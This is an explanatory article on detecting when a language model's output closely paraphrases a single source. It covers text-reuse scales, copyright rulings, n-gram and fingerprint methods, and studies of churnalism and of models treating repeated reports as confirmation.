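# Detecting Close Paraphrase of a Single Source in Language Model Outputs

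## What counts as close paraphrase of a single source?

Close paraphrase is text that keeps the content, order and detail of an earlier text while changing its wording. Students and reporters have long written it, and language models produce it too. A model's answer often looks like a summary of many documents, but sometimes it is a single document reworded sentence by sentence, with no visible sign of this. A reader may then mistake one company's or one council's account for the shared view of several independent sources, and the people who wrote the original get no credit.

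The *output* is the text under examination, and a *candidate source* is an earlier document from which it may derive. *Text reuse* is any use of an earlier text in a later one, whether copied or reworded, permitted or not. Close paraphrase is a form of text reuse that falls between verbatim copying, which an ordinary text search can find, and *synthesis*, in which the writer combines content from several sources.

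Under a common definition, repeated in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), a machine paraphrase only has to be close to its source in meaning and use different words. This definition is too loose for identifying close paraphrase, because a one-line summary of a long article would meet it. A close paraphrase also makes the source's points in roughly the same order and keeps most of its details.

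*A German Corpus for Text Similarity Detection Tasks* (Torres-Moreno, Sierra and Peinl, 2014) describes ten rewrites of a German Wikipedia article on *Baumkuchen*, a type of cake. For the basic rewrites, the writer substituted synonyms, reordered parts within a sentence, and added or dropped at most one sentence. For the complex rewrites, the writer split and merged sentences, moved pieces between them, and stated facts less directly, changing "1855" to the middle of the nineteenth century and Dresden to the capital of Saxony. All ten rewrites have the same source, but each vaguer date or dropped sentence loses some detail, and there is no agreed numerical threshold at which a paraphrase stops being close.

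### One press note, three outputs

The council of Eastmere, an invented town, issues this press note:

> Eastmere Council will close the Mill Street bridge on 3 March for eleven weeks. Engineers found rust in four of its six supports during a January inspection. Buses will run along Quay Road, and the repairs will cost £2.4 million.

A near copy changes a word here and there:

> Eastmere Council will shut the Mill Street bridge on 3 March for eleven weeks. Engineers found rust in four of its six supports during a January inspection. Buses will run along Quay Road, and repairs will cost £2.4 million.

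A close paraphrase might run like this:

> Eastmere's Mill Street crossing will close to traffic for about two and a half months from early March, the local authority says. A check at the start of the year found corrosion in two thirds of the piers. Buses will use Quay Road, and the cost is £2.4m.

For the synthesis the model needs two more notes. In one, the bus company announces that journeys on route 7 will take nine minutes longer and that it will halve fares during the closure. In the other, the traders' association expects shops near the bridge to lose a fifth of their trade and calls for a cut in local taxes. Out of the three notes comes:

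> Eastmere's Mill Street bridge will close on 3 March for eleven weeks, and the £2.4 million repair is only part of the cost. Journeys on bus route 7 will take nine minutes longer, and the bus company will halve fares to compensate. Nearby shopkeepers expect to lose a fifth of their trade and want a tax cut.

The longest phrases that the close paraphrase shares with the council's note are two-word place names, Mill Street and Quay Road. Yet it repeats every fact in the note except who did the inspecting, and in the same order. The synthesis shares a longer phrase with the note, "on 3 March for eleven weeks", so a count of shared phrases would wrongly rank it as the closer paraphrase. It is a synthesis because its main point, that the repair is only part of the cost, is in none of the three notes and emerges only when they are read together.

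### The METER scale

Probably the oldest scale for this problem comes from newspapers. Clough, Gaizauskas and colleagues (2002), in *METER*, wanted to grade how far a newspaper story depends on the copy of a news agency, and knew of no earlier computational work on the task. Journalists designed the scale, which has three classes:

- A *wholly derived* article consists entirely of text rewritten from the agency's copy.
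- A *partially derived* article takes some of its text from the agency and also draws on other sources.
- A *non-derived* article does not use the agency as a source, though the two may share words because they report the same event.

The classes are based on the judgement of trained journalists because a formula would have assumed what the project set out to discover.

A finer set of labels applies to the words inside an article: *verbatim*, *rewrite* (the same information in a different form) and *new* (information absent from the agency's copy). One example is a court report about a motorist who hit the Queen Mother's car. A tabloid changed the agency's "drink-driver" to "DRUNK driver", "ran into" to "ploughed into", and the official Daimler to a "limo". It also cut two words and added "yesterday".

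The near copy and the close paraphrase of the Eastmere note are both wholly derived on this scale. Only the word-level labels separate them, since the near copy is almost all verbatim and the close paraphrase is almost all rewrite. The synthesis is partially derived from the council's note. A story by a reporter who walked to the bridge and telephoned the engineers would be non-derived, even if it repeatedly mentioned Mill Street and eleven weeks.

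The middle class is the least useful for judging language models because it includes both a balanced synthesis of three notes and a close paraphrase of one note to which the model has added a single sentence from elsewhere. A reader who wants to know whether an answer rests on one party's account needs to tell those two apart.

### How a source reaches an output

A source can reach a model's output by two routes. In one, the source is in the text the model receives when it writes, because a user pasted it in or a search tool fetched it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described the search version in a court brief, which PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* summarises. The user's question becomes a search query, Microsoft's Bing returns links and short snippets, the model picks the pages that look relevant, and the system then requests those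 pages. Facts from them go into an answer with links.

A model can also copy a source that was in its training data. In *COPYBENCH*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) name memorization, a model's ability to reproduce training text, as the root cause of such copying.

A lawsuit by news publishers against Cohere, a developer of language models, illustrates both settings. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025), the publishers alleged that with web retrieval on, Cohere's models returned verbatim copies, long excerpts and "substitutive summaries" of their articles. They also alleged that with retrieval off, the models often responded to a request for a particular article by fabricating one under the publisher's name. Because such fabrications do not derive from the source they name, a model's own attributions should not be taken as evidence of where its text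 came from.

Whether anyone knows the candidate sources depends on how the text reached the model. When a search tool fetched it, the operator has a log of perhaps a handful of pages and can compare the output with each. An outsider usually sees only the links in the answer, which may not match everything the model received. The amount of text the model received also matters. OpenAI, a defendant with a stake in the figure, told the court that only Bing's snippets were involved in more than 96 percent of the instances in which the plaintiffs allege that its browsing feature made an infringing copy. If a model saw only a snippet but its answer follows the whole article, the rest must have come from elsewhere, such as another page or the training data.

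When the source may be in the training data, the candidates are every document in the collection, often billions, and developers seldom publish that collection. An investigator has to search the open web or a substitute collection instead, so finding no match proves little. For example, if a model without a search tool describes the Eastmere closure a year later, its source could be the council's note or any local news site that reprinted it.

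### Four questions about one text

People conflate four questions about an output like this: whether an AI wrote it, whether it resembles a given source, whether it derives from that source, and whether the use was wrong. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

AI involvement neither implies reuse of a source nor is necessary for it, as Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Representational Similarity*. A model may write something independent, and a trainee reporter could have typed the Eastmere paraphrase by hand. *IdeaLens* (2026) describes an experiment that reduced 1,000 documents, half labelled as human writing and half as AI writing, to outlines of their ideas and then reworded the outlines. The reworded outlines shared under 1% of their five-word runs with the documents but stayed close to them in meaning, scoring 0.76 on a similarity scale where chance gives 0.26.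 Pangram 4, a detector of AI writing, labelled almost all the reworded human documents as AI because it responded to the rewording, even though people had supplied the ideas.

Anyone who has two texts can measure how closely they resemble each other. Derivation, or *source dependence*, is a fact about history, namely that somebody or something used the source to make the output. Two newspapers that each reword the council's note will closely resemble each other although neither used the other. Torres-Moreno and colleagues give the example of newswires that share an agency source. Guo and colleagues stress that the opposite also happens, when heavy rewriting leaves an output only weakly similar to the document it relies on. Their detection score measures how much a candidate source helps a language model predict the output, but they warn that a shared topic, the same names or a similar style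 can raise the score without any derivation.

Comparing texts cannot show whether the use was wrong, because that depends on rules and customs. Clough and colleagues call newspapers' reuse of agency copy "benign", since newspapers subscribe to the agency to use its copy. Councils send out press notes hoping that someone will repeat them. An uncredited close paraphrase of the Eastmere note therefore does not harm the council, though readers might still want to know that the whole story came from the council that let the bridge rust.

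### Missing credit and copied expression

Plagiarism and copyright infringement, the two offences that usually come up, are different. Plagiarism is a failure to give credit. The US rule for publicly funded health research, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Plagiarism* (2024), defines it as taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without appropriate credit. Because the definition includes ideas, rewording a source does not excuse a failure to credit it. The rule exempts limited reuse of stock phrases that describe a common method. Institutions must apply the revised rules to allegations they receive from 1 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*.

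Copyright infringement is the copying of an author's protected expression, with or without credit. Chen and colleagues point out that it and plagiarism can each occur without the other. A scientist who rewords another team's findings without citing them commits plagiarism but probably does not infringe copyright. A website that reprints long passages of a novel and credits the novelist is not plagiarizing, but it may well infringe copyright.

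The scientist does not infringe copyright because anyone may reuse facts. Copyright protects original expression, and a person who reports a fact did not create it. A press officer who announces that the Mill Street bridge is rusting can own the way the announcement is expressed, but not the fact itself. US courts therefore ask whether the defendant actually copied the original, and whether the result is substantially similar to its protectable parts. The first question concerns derivation, and the second concerns resemblance after the bare facts are excluded.

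Two New York rulings in 2025 reached different results on reworded outputs. In April the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting over ChatGPT and Copilot summaries of its articles, most of them bullet-point lists. The court held that the summaries took no protected expression because they presented the facts with a different arrangement, sentence structure and phrasing. In October Judge Sidney Stein allowed a claim over ChatGPT's plot summaries of George R. R. Martin's novels to proceed. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) reports that Stein found a summary conveyed the feel of the original "by parroting the plot, characters, and themes", and distinguished the case from the news summaries. The likely reason is that a novelist, unlike a reporter,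 invents the events.

The November ruling in the Cohere case is the most relevant to close paraphrase of news. Loeb & Loeb report that the court refused to dismiss the claim over "substitutive summaries", and that the alleged copying included an article's organisation and writing style as well as its phrases. The ruling is directly relevant to the Eastmere paraphrase, which changes the phrasing and sentence structure but keeps the council's arrangement. The summaries that were not found to infringe in April had changed the phrasing, sentence structure and arrangement.

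The Cohere ruling is still weak guidance on pure paraphrase. Of the 75 examples before the court, 50 contained alleged verbatim copying and 25 mixed verbatim copying with close paraphrase, so none was paraphrase alone. *Reflections on Judge McMahon’s denial of partial motion to dismiss* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) raises the possibility that Cohere was referring only to the non-verbatim outputs when it argued that its summaries were new sentences built on bare facts. Judge McMahon did not read the argument that way. The October and November rulings also decided only that the claims could proceed. Whether training on copyrighted text is fair use, a legal exception for some unlicensed copying, is a separate dispute that was still before Judge Stein in November 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

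### Two stages of detection, and how to count the errors

Software can help assess resemblance and, less directly, derivation. The classical procedure starts with *source retrieval*, which searches a large collection for documents from which the output may derive. It then compares the output with each candidate, usually by *text alignment*, which matches passages of the output to their source passages. Retrieval has to be fast because it covers the whole collection, whereas comparison can be slow because it covers only a shortlist.

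Guo and colleagues tested this approach on 200 suspicious scientific documents and a collection of 86,822 possible sources. Fast searches cut the collection to 1,000 candidates per document, and a language model then scored each candidate. One of their shortlists contained about 98.5% of the true sources. Later comparison could not recover the rest because retrieval had missed them. If a search log already lists the candidates, the retrieval stage is unnecessary.

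Three numbers describe how well a detector performs. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are close paraphrases of some source, and a detector flags 24 outputs, 16 correctly and 8 wrongly.

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of accusations that are right | 16 of 24, or 67% |
| Recall | share of real cases found | 16 of 20, or 80% |
| False positive rate | share of innocent texts accused | 8 of 80, or 10% |

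Unlike the other two measures, precision depends on how common the real cases are. If the same detector checks 1,000 outputs that include the 20 real cases, it still finds 16, but it also wrongly flags a tenth of the other 980, or 98 texts. Precision drops from 67% to 14%.

A detector's precision depends on how many of the tested pairs are real cases of reuse. On a set of document pairs that Guo and colleagues used, a detector based on overlapping wording reached a precision of 85% and a recall of 96%. Its precision was high despite a false positive rate of 39% because about 70% of the pairs were real cases. If only one pair in ten were real, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 22%, so nearly four in five flagged pairs would not be cases of reuse.

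## How do detectors find reused wording?

Most detectors of overlapping wording follow the same four steps. They remove differences that do not matter, cut each text into short runs of words or characters, count the runs that two texts share, and join neighbouring matches into passages. Anyone can check the first three by hand on a text as short as the Eastmere note.

### Normalising and cutting

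Normalising usually means converting text to lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces. Gienapp, Kircheis and colleagues (2021), who compared 4.2 million papers with one another in *A large dataset of scientific text reuse in Open-Access publications*, also deleted references, tables and all numbers, because such standardised material had produced many false matches. Deleting numbers would be a poor choice for the Eastmere note, where "3 March" and "£2.4 million" are among the best clues.

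Detectors then cut the text into *n-grams*, runs of n consecutive words or characters. The runs overlap, so "Eastmere Council will close the" contains three 3-grams: "eastmere council will", "council will close" and "will close the". The council's note has 40 words and therefore 38 3-grams.

Choosing n, the length of the runs being compared, is a compromise. Short runs match by accident, since almost any two English texts share "of the". Long runs can miss copies with small edits, because changing a single word alters every run that includes it, up to n of them, as Broder points out in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*. Belinkov, Magidow and colleagues (2018), in *Studying the History of the Arabic Language*, give about four words or sixteen characters as typical. They explain that people use n-grams because edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions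 that turn one text into the other, is too slow for a collection like theirs, with 1.5 billion words. Using a method built for approximate matches, they identified nearly 20% of that collection as reused text.

### Jaccard similarity and containment

Let A be the set of n-grams in the output and B the set in the source. There are two standard ways to turn the overlap into a number between 0 and 1:

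- Jaccard similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the shared n-grams divided by all the different n-grams in either text.
- Containment of A in B = |A ∩ B| / |A|, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the source.

Jaccard similarity, which Broder calls resemblance, and containment give different scores when the texts differ in length, as a model's short answer and a long web page usually do. Suppose the output has 50 n-grams, the source has 500, and they share 40. Jaccard similarity is 40 / (50 + 500 − 40), or about 0.08, which suggests almost no reuse. Containment is 40 / 50, or 0.8, because four fifths of the answer's n-grams appear in the source. The 460 source n-grams that the model left out do not lower this score.

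Containment is directional. If a model rewords a short press note and includes it in a long answer, the containment of the output in the note will be low, so the containment of the note in the output is the more useful measure.

On the Eastmere texts, with 3-grams, the near copy has 37 runs, of which 32 occur in the council's note, so its containment is 0.86. The word "shut" accounts for three of the unmatched runs and the missing "the" for the other two. The close paraphrase shares only two of its 46 runs, "quay road and" and "road and the", which gives 0.04. Both match because, once the comma is removed, the place name Quay Road is followed by two very common words. The synthesis shares five of its 55 runs, or 0.09. Containment therefore identifies the near copy easily but, like a count of shared phrases, wrongly ranks the synthesis above the close paraphrase.

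Using a smaller n does not help. Containment of single words is 0.41 for the paraphrase and 0.39 for the synthesis, a difference too small to tell them apart.

### From matches to passages

Text alignment shows where the reuse is, which a containment score for a whole document does not. It uses a procedure called seed and extend. Gienapp and colleagues cut each paper into 8-grams, moving along one word at a time, and treated every 8-gram that occurs in both papers as a seed. They then joined seeds that lay within 250 characters of each other in both papers into a single passage. When someone copies two consecutive sentences and inserts a new one between them, the seeds form two groups, which are joined into one passage if the new sentence is short enough.

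Gienapp and colleagues chose the values 250 and 8 by testing many settings on 10,000 document pairs from PAN, a series of plagiarism-detection contests, and favouring precision. Their precision was 0.93 and their recall was 0.46. Recall was 0.1 on pairs where the reused text was a human-written summary.

PAN still uses a method of this kind as its baseline. As Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Team jr at Generative Plagiarism Detection 2025*, the method removes all punctuation and spaces, finds 50-character sequences that occur in both documents, and extends each match as far as it will go. It is fast, but it found only about a tenth of the text that language models had reworded for the 2025 contest.

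### Fingerprints, for collections of millions

Comparing every pair of documents in a large collection is impractical. The 757,000 articles in one study of arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, make about 280 billion pairs. Fingerprinting reduces the work by replacing each n-gram with a *hash*, a number computed from the text so that identical n-grams always get the same number, and storing only some of the hashes. A lookup table lists the documents in which each stored hash occurs. To check a new output, the software looks up the output's hashes and ignores every document that doesn't appear in the results.

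A detector that stores only some of a file's hashes can't simply keep every tenth one, because one extra letter at the start of a file shifts all the positions, and the detector then keeps different hashes from two otherwise identical copies. Keeping every hash divisible by some number p avoids that problem but leaves gaps. In *Winnowing*, Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken tried this on 500,000 web pages with p = 50 and found a stretch of almost 30,000 characters with no stored hashes, where copying would go undetected.

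Their own method, *winnowing*, slides a window along the sequence of hashes and keeps the smallest hash in each window, taking the rightmost in a tie. In their worked example, the line "A do run run run, a do run run" becomes a string of 21 letters with 17 runs of five characters. With windows of four hashes, winnowing keeps five of the 17. Neighbouring windows usually have the same smallest hash, so few hashes are stored, and because every window contributes one, there are no long gaps between them. For windows of w hashes, the expected share kept is 2 / (w + 1). Any match of at least w + n − 1 consecutive characters (or words, if the n-grams are made of words) is certain to leave a shared fingerprint. The method also handles reordering, since a paragraph keeps nearly all of its fingerprints wherever it moves.

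*MinHash*, which grew out of Broder's work, estimates Jaccard similarity from a small sample. If all possible n-grams are ranked at random, the lowest-ranked one that occurs in either of two texts is equally likely to be any n-gram in their combined set. The chance that it occurs in both texts is therefore exactly their Jaccard similarity. For the council's note and the near copy, that chance is 32 in 43, or 0.74. One n-gram is too small a sample to give a good estimate, but the software can keep the hundred lowest-ranked n-grams of each document. Of the hundred lowest-ranked n-grams in the combined set, the fraction that occur in both documents is a fair estimate of their similarity. Broder judged 100 samples reasonable and 200 more than enough, at 300 to 800 bytes per document, and used the approach to group 30 million web pages by similarity.

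The fixed sample size makes it hard to detect a paragraph copied from a book, which is the kind of case that matters with language models. Schleimer and colleagues explain that the book's hundred lowest-ranked n-grams will probably include none from that paragraph, so the two will not match. Broder's alternative lets the sample grow with the document and can estimate containment, but he warns that it is error-prone when a very short text is contained in a much longer one. A common solution is to sample each passage separately instead of the whole document. Gienapp and colleagues split each paper into 50-word passages and stored ten MinHash values for each passage.

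Their filter can miss pairs that the later alignment could match, although they describe it as guaranteed to pass on every such pair. Two 50-word passages that share nine words have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.1, so the chance that at least one of ten values agrees is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Longer reuse has more chances to pass, and identical passages always pass, so the filter mostly loses short matches.

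### Words in the same order, with gaps

N-gram matching leaves out everything between one match and the next, whereas the *longest common subsequence* spans those gaps. It is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with any number of other words in between. For the council's note and the close paraphrase, it has 13 words: *mill, street, march, found, in, of, buses, will, quay, road, and, the, cost*.

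ROUGE-L turns this length into a score. It was first used to grade machine-written summaries against human ones, and is now also used to test for memorization. Dividing 13 by the paraphrase's 48 words gives a precision (P) of 0.27, and dividing it by the note's 40 words gives a recall (R) of 0.33. The usual score is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which is 0.30 here.

A ROUGE-L score of 0.30 is weak evidence of reused wording, because the synthesis scores 0.29, with a common subsequence of 14 words with the note. The common subsequences behind both scores include words such as "of" and "the", which would appear in roughly the same order in almost any two English texts of this length. Computing ROUGE-L also takes time proportional to the product of the two texts' lengths, so it suits a shortlist better than a large collection.

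### Making rare words count most

Sharing the word "Eastmere" is much better evidence of reuse than sharing the word "the". *TF-IDF* accounts for this by giving each word a weight. Zhang (2025), in *Lecture 4*, writes the weight as the number of times the word occurs in the document multiplied by log(N / n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. If a collection has a million news pages and "the" occurs in all of them, its weight is zero, because log 1 is zero. With natural logarithms, "bridge" gets 3.9 per occurrence if it is in 20,000 pages, and "Eastmere" gets 9.2 if it is in 100.

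Software compares two texts by listing each text's weights and computing the cosine similarity of the lists, which is 1 when the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. Luo and colleagues used cosine similarity to discard unpromising sentence pairs. They applied a Jaccard test on runs of three characters to pairs scoring above 0.7, then ran a slower trained classifier only on the pairs that passed.

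*BM25* is a refinement that search engines use to rank documents for a query. Here the query can be the whole output. As Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25* sets out, it keeps the rarity weight but adjusts for repetition and length. Each word of the query adds to a document's score

rarity × tf × (k + 1) / (tf + k × (1 − b + b × L))

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document and L is the document's length divided by the average length. The constant k, usually between 1.2 and 2, controls how quickly repetition stops paying. With k = 1.5 and a document of average length, one occurrence multiplies the rarity weight by 1, two by 1.43, ten by 2.17, and no number of repetitions gets past 2.5. The constant b, usually 0.75, sets how heavily the formula penalises long documents, which contain more words simply because they are long.

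BM25 suits source retrieval because names tend to survive rewording. The close paraphrase still contains Mill, Street, Quay and Road, and also Eastmere if the software strips the possessive. A BM25 search would therefore probably rank the council's note near the top, even though the two texts share almost no 3-grams. It would also rank every other page about the closure near the top. BM25 ignores word order, so it finds documents on the same subject, and the next stage has to identify which one the model reworded.

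### What turned up in scientific papers

In *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus*, Citron and Ginsparg (2014) examined 757,000 arXiv articles posted between 1991 and 2012. They compared seven-word sequences (7-grams), partly because the six-word phrase "this paper is organized as follows" appears in tens of thousands of articles. Winnowing with windows of six left one hash in 3.6, close to the predicted two in seven, and the whole hash table fitted in about 12 gigabytes of memory.

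They also removed standard phrasing, which they defined as any 7-gram that occurs in articles by at least four groups of authors with no members in common. This removed only about 4% of the stored hashes, mostly boilerplate such as copyright notices and conference templates.

The remaining overlap was still extensive, and most of it was authors reusing their own text. Overlapping pairs of articles that shared an author were about ten times as common as those in which one article cited the other, and about a hundred times as common as those with neither link. In roughly 2% of all articles, at least half of the 7-grams also appeared in some other article. This share was about 7% among reviews, theses and conference papers, where recycling text is often accepted, and under 0.6% among the rest.

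Gienapp and colleagues found 91 million cases of reuse in 4.2 million papers. They describe the cases as mainly "innocent" but don't count how many are. Their data support this description, since nine in ten cases cover at most 1% of a paper, and cases cluster in the last 5% of the text, where authors put acknowledgements, contribution statements and licence wording. A detector that reported every shared 8-gram as suspicious would mostly report innocent reuse of this kind.

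Neither study gives a good estimate of how often scientists paraphrase closely, because both detected reuse by matching seven or eight unchanged words in a row. The four-groups rule would also be risky to apply to news. Citron and Ginsparg accept that it hides text several groups copied independently, because that rarely happens in physics papers, but it happens constantly with press notes. If five unconnected local sites reprinted the Eastmere note, the rule would classify the council's sentences as standard phrasing and delete the wording that identifies the source.

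### Three ways of changing the note

The effect of an edit depends on the score. One edit to the council's note replaces five words with synonyms (*shut* for *close*, *discovered* for *found*, *piers* for *supports*, *travel* for *run*, and *work* for *repairs*). Another keeps the words but moves the sentence about buses to the front. The close paraphrase is a full rewrite of the note.

| Version | Containment (3-grams) | Jaccard (3-grams) | ROUGE-L |
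|---|---|---|---|
| Five synonyms swapped | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Last sentence moved to the front | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Full rewrite | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Synthesis, for comparison | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

Swapping five of 40 words changes 15 of the 38 3-grams, because each swap changes three. ROUGE-L loses only the five swapped words. Moving a sentence lowers ROUGE-L more, because the 13 words that are now out of order no longer count, while 3-gram containment barely changes because only the 3-grams that cross a sentence boundary are different. The move does not change the TF-IDF score, and the swaps lower it only slightly because the place names remain.

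The full rewrite scores below the match threshold on all three measures in the table. A threshold low enough to flag it would also flag the synthesis.

With longer n-grams, each swapped word breaks more matches. At seven or eight words, the paraphrase and the synthesis have no matches, and the version with five synonyms matches only in one unbroken run of eleven words, from "the Mill Street bridge" to "Engineers". The arXiv system is only guaranteed to find runs of at least twelve words, so it would probably detect this one but might miss it.

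## What has been learned from tracing news stories to press releases and agency copy?

A reporter writing about the Mill Street bridge probably worked from the council's note, a news agency's report of it, or both. News is well suited to testing source tracing because a story has few likely sources, and each is dated and either public or at least on file. Researchers can therefore check where thousands of stories came from, which nobody can do for most of what a language model writes.

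Studies that trace news stories to press releases and agency copy have mostly looked for *churnalism*, a word that the journalist Nick Davies popularized in his book *Flat Earth News*. *Churnalism Exposed* (Moore, 2011) defines it as an article published as journalism that is "essentially a press release without much added".

### Two weeks of British news

Davies drew on research at Cardiff University. In *A Compromised Fourth Estate?*, Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008) examined 2,207 domestic news items in five national newspapers and 402 on radio and television, all from two weeks in spring 2006. For each item, researchers searched for press releases, agency copy and earlier coverage containing the same material.

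Only 1% of the newspaper stories had bylines crediting the Press Association, Britain's main domestic news agency, or another agency. Yet 30% repeated copy from agencies or other media almost word for word, and a further 19% relied mainly on such copy. The team traced 19% wholly or mainly to press releases and other publicity. Together, these two kinds of material were the whole or main source of 60% of newspaper stories, and only 12% showed no trace of either. Broadcast stories relied on them less, with 34% coming wholly or mainly from them and 18% showing no trace.

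These figures probably understate the influence of publicists, because some publicity leaves no document to find. The publicist of Noel Edmonds, a television presenter, told the researchers that he placed interviews with a few chosen outlets and no longer relied on press releases. The researchers put 13% of newspaper stories in a separate category because the stories looked like publicity but they could find no press release. Moore writes that 54% of British press articles can be at least partly sourced to public relations, but that figure includes these suspected cases, and the verified figure is 41%.

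A match with agency copy could also suggest copying where there was none. Lewis and colleagues accept that a reporter may have got the same facts and quotations directly from the agency's source. They think this is unlikely because most journalists look at the agency copy first, but they offer no test for whether it happened with a particular story.

### A matching tool for readers

The Media Standards Trust, a British non-profit organisation, launched the public website Churnalism.com on 23 February 2011. Visitors pasted in a press release, and the site compared it with more than three million articles from the national press, the BBC and Sky News. In *Churnalism.com Reveals Press Release Copy in News Stories*, Moore (2011) reported that the site had 50,000 visitors in its first two weeks.

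Moore, who directed the trust, describes the method in *Churnalism Exposed*. His team first looked for distinctive words shared by a release and an article. This found articles on the same subject but did not reliably find copies, so they switched to fingerprints of 15-character strings. The site reported how much of the release each article had reused, which is the containment of the release in the article. It suggested that anything above 20% might be churnalism. One *Daily Express* article used 52% of a release from Migration Watch UK, a group that lobbies against immigration.

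If spaces and punctuation count as characters, the near copy of the Eastmere note contains about 83% of the note's 15-character strings, the synthesis 10% and the close paraphrase 3%. The site would have flagged only the near copy.

The site also couldn't find anything until someone supplied the press release. Moore (2013), in *How to Detect Original Journalism vs. Churnalism from Press Releases*, attributes the site's limited success to this. An American version, built with the Sunlight Foundation, an open-government advocacy group, collected releases itself and alerted people in their browsers as they read. The British site added its own browser extension in 2014 (Nieman Lab, 2014).

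The trust's most convincing evidence came from a hoax. The trust helped the film director Chris Atkins send newspapers invented stories, including one about a "chastity garter" that texts a woman's partner when her pulse quickens. The *Daily Mail* put it on the front page of its website, the *Daily Star* printed it, and outlets in India, Germany and the United States followed. Because no such garter existed, every one of those reports must have come from the hoax release, however thoroughly a journalist had reworded it, whereas similarity scores cannot identify a source with that certainty.

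### What METER's scores could separate

The METER project gave researchers labelled examples on which to test a score. Clough and colleagues collected 1,716 texts from July 1999 to June 2000, covering 265 news events in court reporting and show business. Of these texts, 772 were Press Association copy and 944 were stories from nine newspapers that subscribed to the agency. Journalists judged 300 of the newspaper stories to be wholly derived from the agency's copy, 438 partially derived and 206 non-derived. The agency had a practical interest in the results because it might one day charge newspapers by the amount of copy they reused.

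The team then tried to predict the class of 769 court stories from their similarity to the agency's copy. Besides n-gram containment they used two other measures:

- *Greedy String Tiling* covers as much of the newspaper story as it can with word runs from the agency copy, taking the longest first and using each word once. Moving a passage costs little, because the passage still matches as a block.
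- Sentence alignment pairs each newspaper sentence with up to three agency sentences, counting shared phrases, shared word stems and synonyms. The story's score is the proportion of its sentences that find a partner.

A simple statistical classifier learned which scores went with which class. The results below are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the three classes.

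| Measure | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Baseline from class sizes alone | 0.333 |
| Containment, 3-grams | 0.601 |
| Greedy String Tiling, runs of three words or more | 0.620 |
| Containment, single words | 0.638 |
| Sentence alignment | 0.645 |
| Containment, words that occur once in the story | 0.646 |
| Best combination | 0.664 |

Every measure beat the baseline comfortably, but the more elaborate ones did little better than counting words. Matching longer runs of words worked less well than matching single words, contrary to earlier work on plagiarism. Clough and colleagues give two likely reasons. Reporters covering the same trial quote the same witnesses, so even independent stories share long runs of words. Journalists who use agency copy also nearly always change it, which breaks up the runs.

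Most of the difficulty came from the partially derived stories. With those removed, sentence alignment alone distinguished wholly derived stories from non-derived ones with an F1 of 0.926. With them included, the best score for detecting any use of agency copy was 0.763. So even in 2002 a program could distinguish completely rewritten agency stories from stories with no agency material. Language models can easily produce answers that mix one dominant source with a little from elsewhere, and these are much harder to detect.

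### One article in five

METER covered nine newspapers and one agency. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) sampled 200,000 articles from across the English-language web, published by 6,877 outlets from 2017 to 2019. It compared the 5-word runs in the first 2,000 characters of each article, using MinHash to estimate Jaccard similarity, and linked articles from different outlets that scored at least 0.6. By this measure, 18.9% of the articles had a near copy at another outlet. The true share must be higher, because the sample holds only about 28% of the collection and many articles' partners are missing from it.

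To find out why articles matched, the team labelled 150 of the linked pairs.

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news agency story | 52 |
| Newspapers with the same owner sharing content | 40 |
| Licensed material, such as syndicated columns | 22 |
| Same press release or statement | 8 |
| One outlet republishing another's article | 1 |
| False match | 27 |

An AI assistant drafted these labels. Two of the authors then labelled 100 pairs from the wider set without seeing the drafts, and agreed on every pair about whether one text depended on another or on a common source. All 27 false matches came from shared boilerplate such as login pages. Deleting every line that occurred in 20 or more articles raised precision from 82% to 97% but lost seven real cases.

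Only eight of the pairs came from press releases, whereas the Cardiff team traced nearly a fifth of newspaper stories to publicity. The method probably explains part of the gap. Two newspapers that each rework a release will seldom produce articles with a Jaccard similarity of 0.6, so this detector mostly finds text that passes between outlets with light editing. When Metales and colleagues removed an article's credit and first line and cut its last 30%, as client newspapers often do, the detector still linked 92% of the copies to their originals. But it linked none of the 600 versions produced when three language models each reworded 200 articles.

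### Copies as confirmations

A reader who sees the same claim in three newspapers may reasonably believe it more, unless all three reprinted one agency story. Metales and colleagues tested whether language models mistake such repetition for independent confirmation. They asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people, such as where someone was born, and showed them one-sentence reports from invented outlets. The models had no other knowledge of these people, and without a report they accepted almost none of the claims. The table gives the share of the false claims that each model accepted.

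| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| phi4 (14B) | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated copies as confirmation, and telling them that the copies had one source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most careful of the four, since identical copies did not make it significantly more likely to accept a claim, but it accepted every false claim that came in three different wordings. Rewording was therefore more effective than copying at getting false claims accepted, at least with this model. Telling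 it that the three wordings were rewrites of one story cut its acceptance to 0.36. But when told that identical reports shared a source, it also rejected the true claims about invented people.

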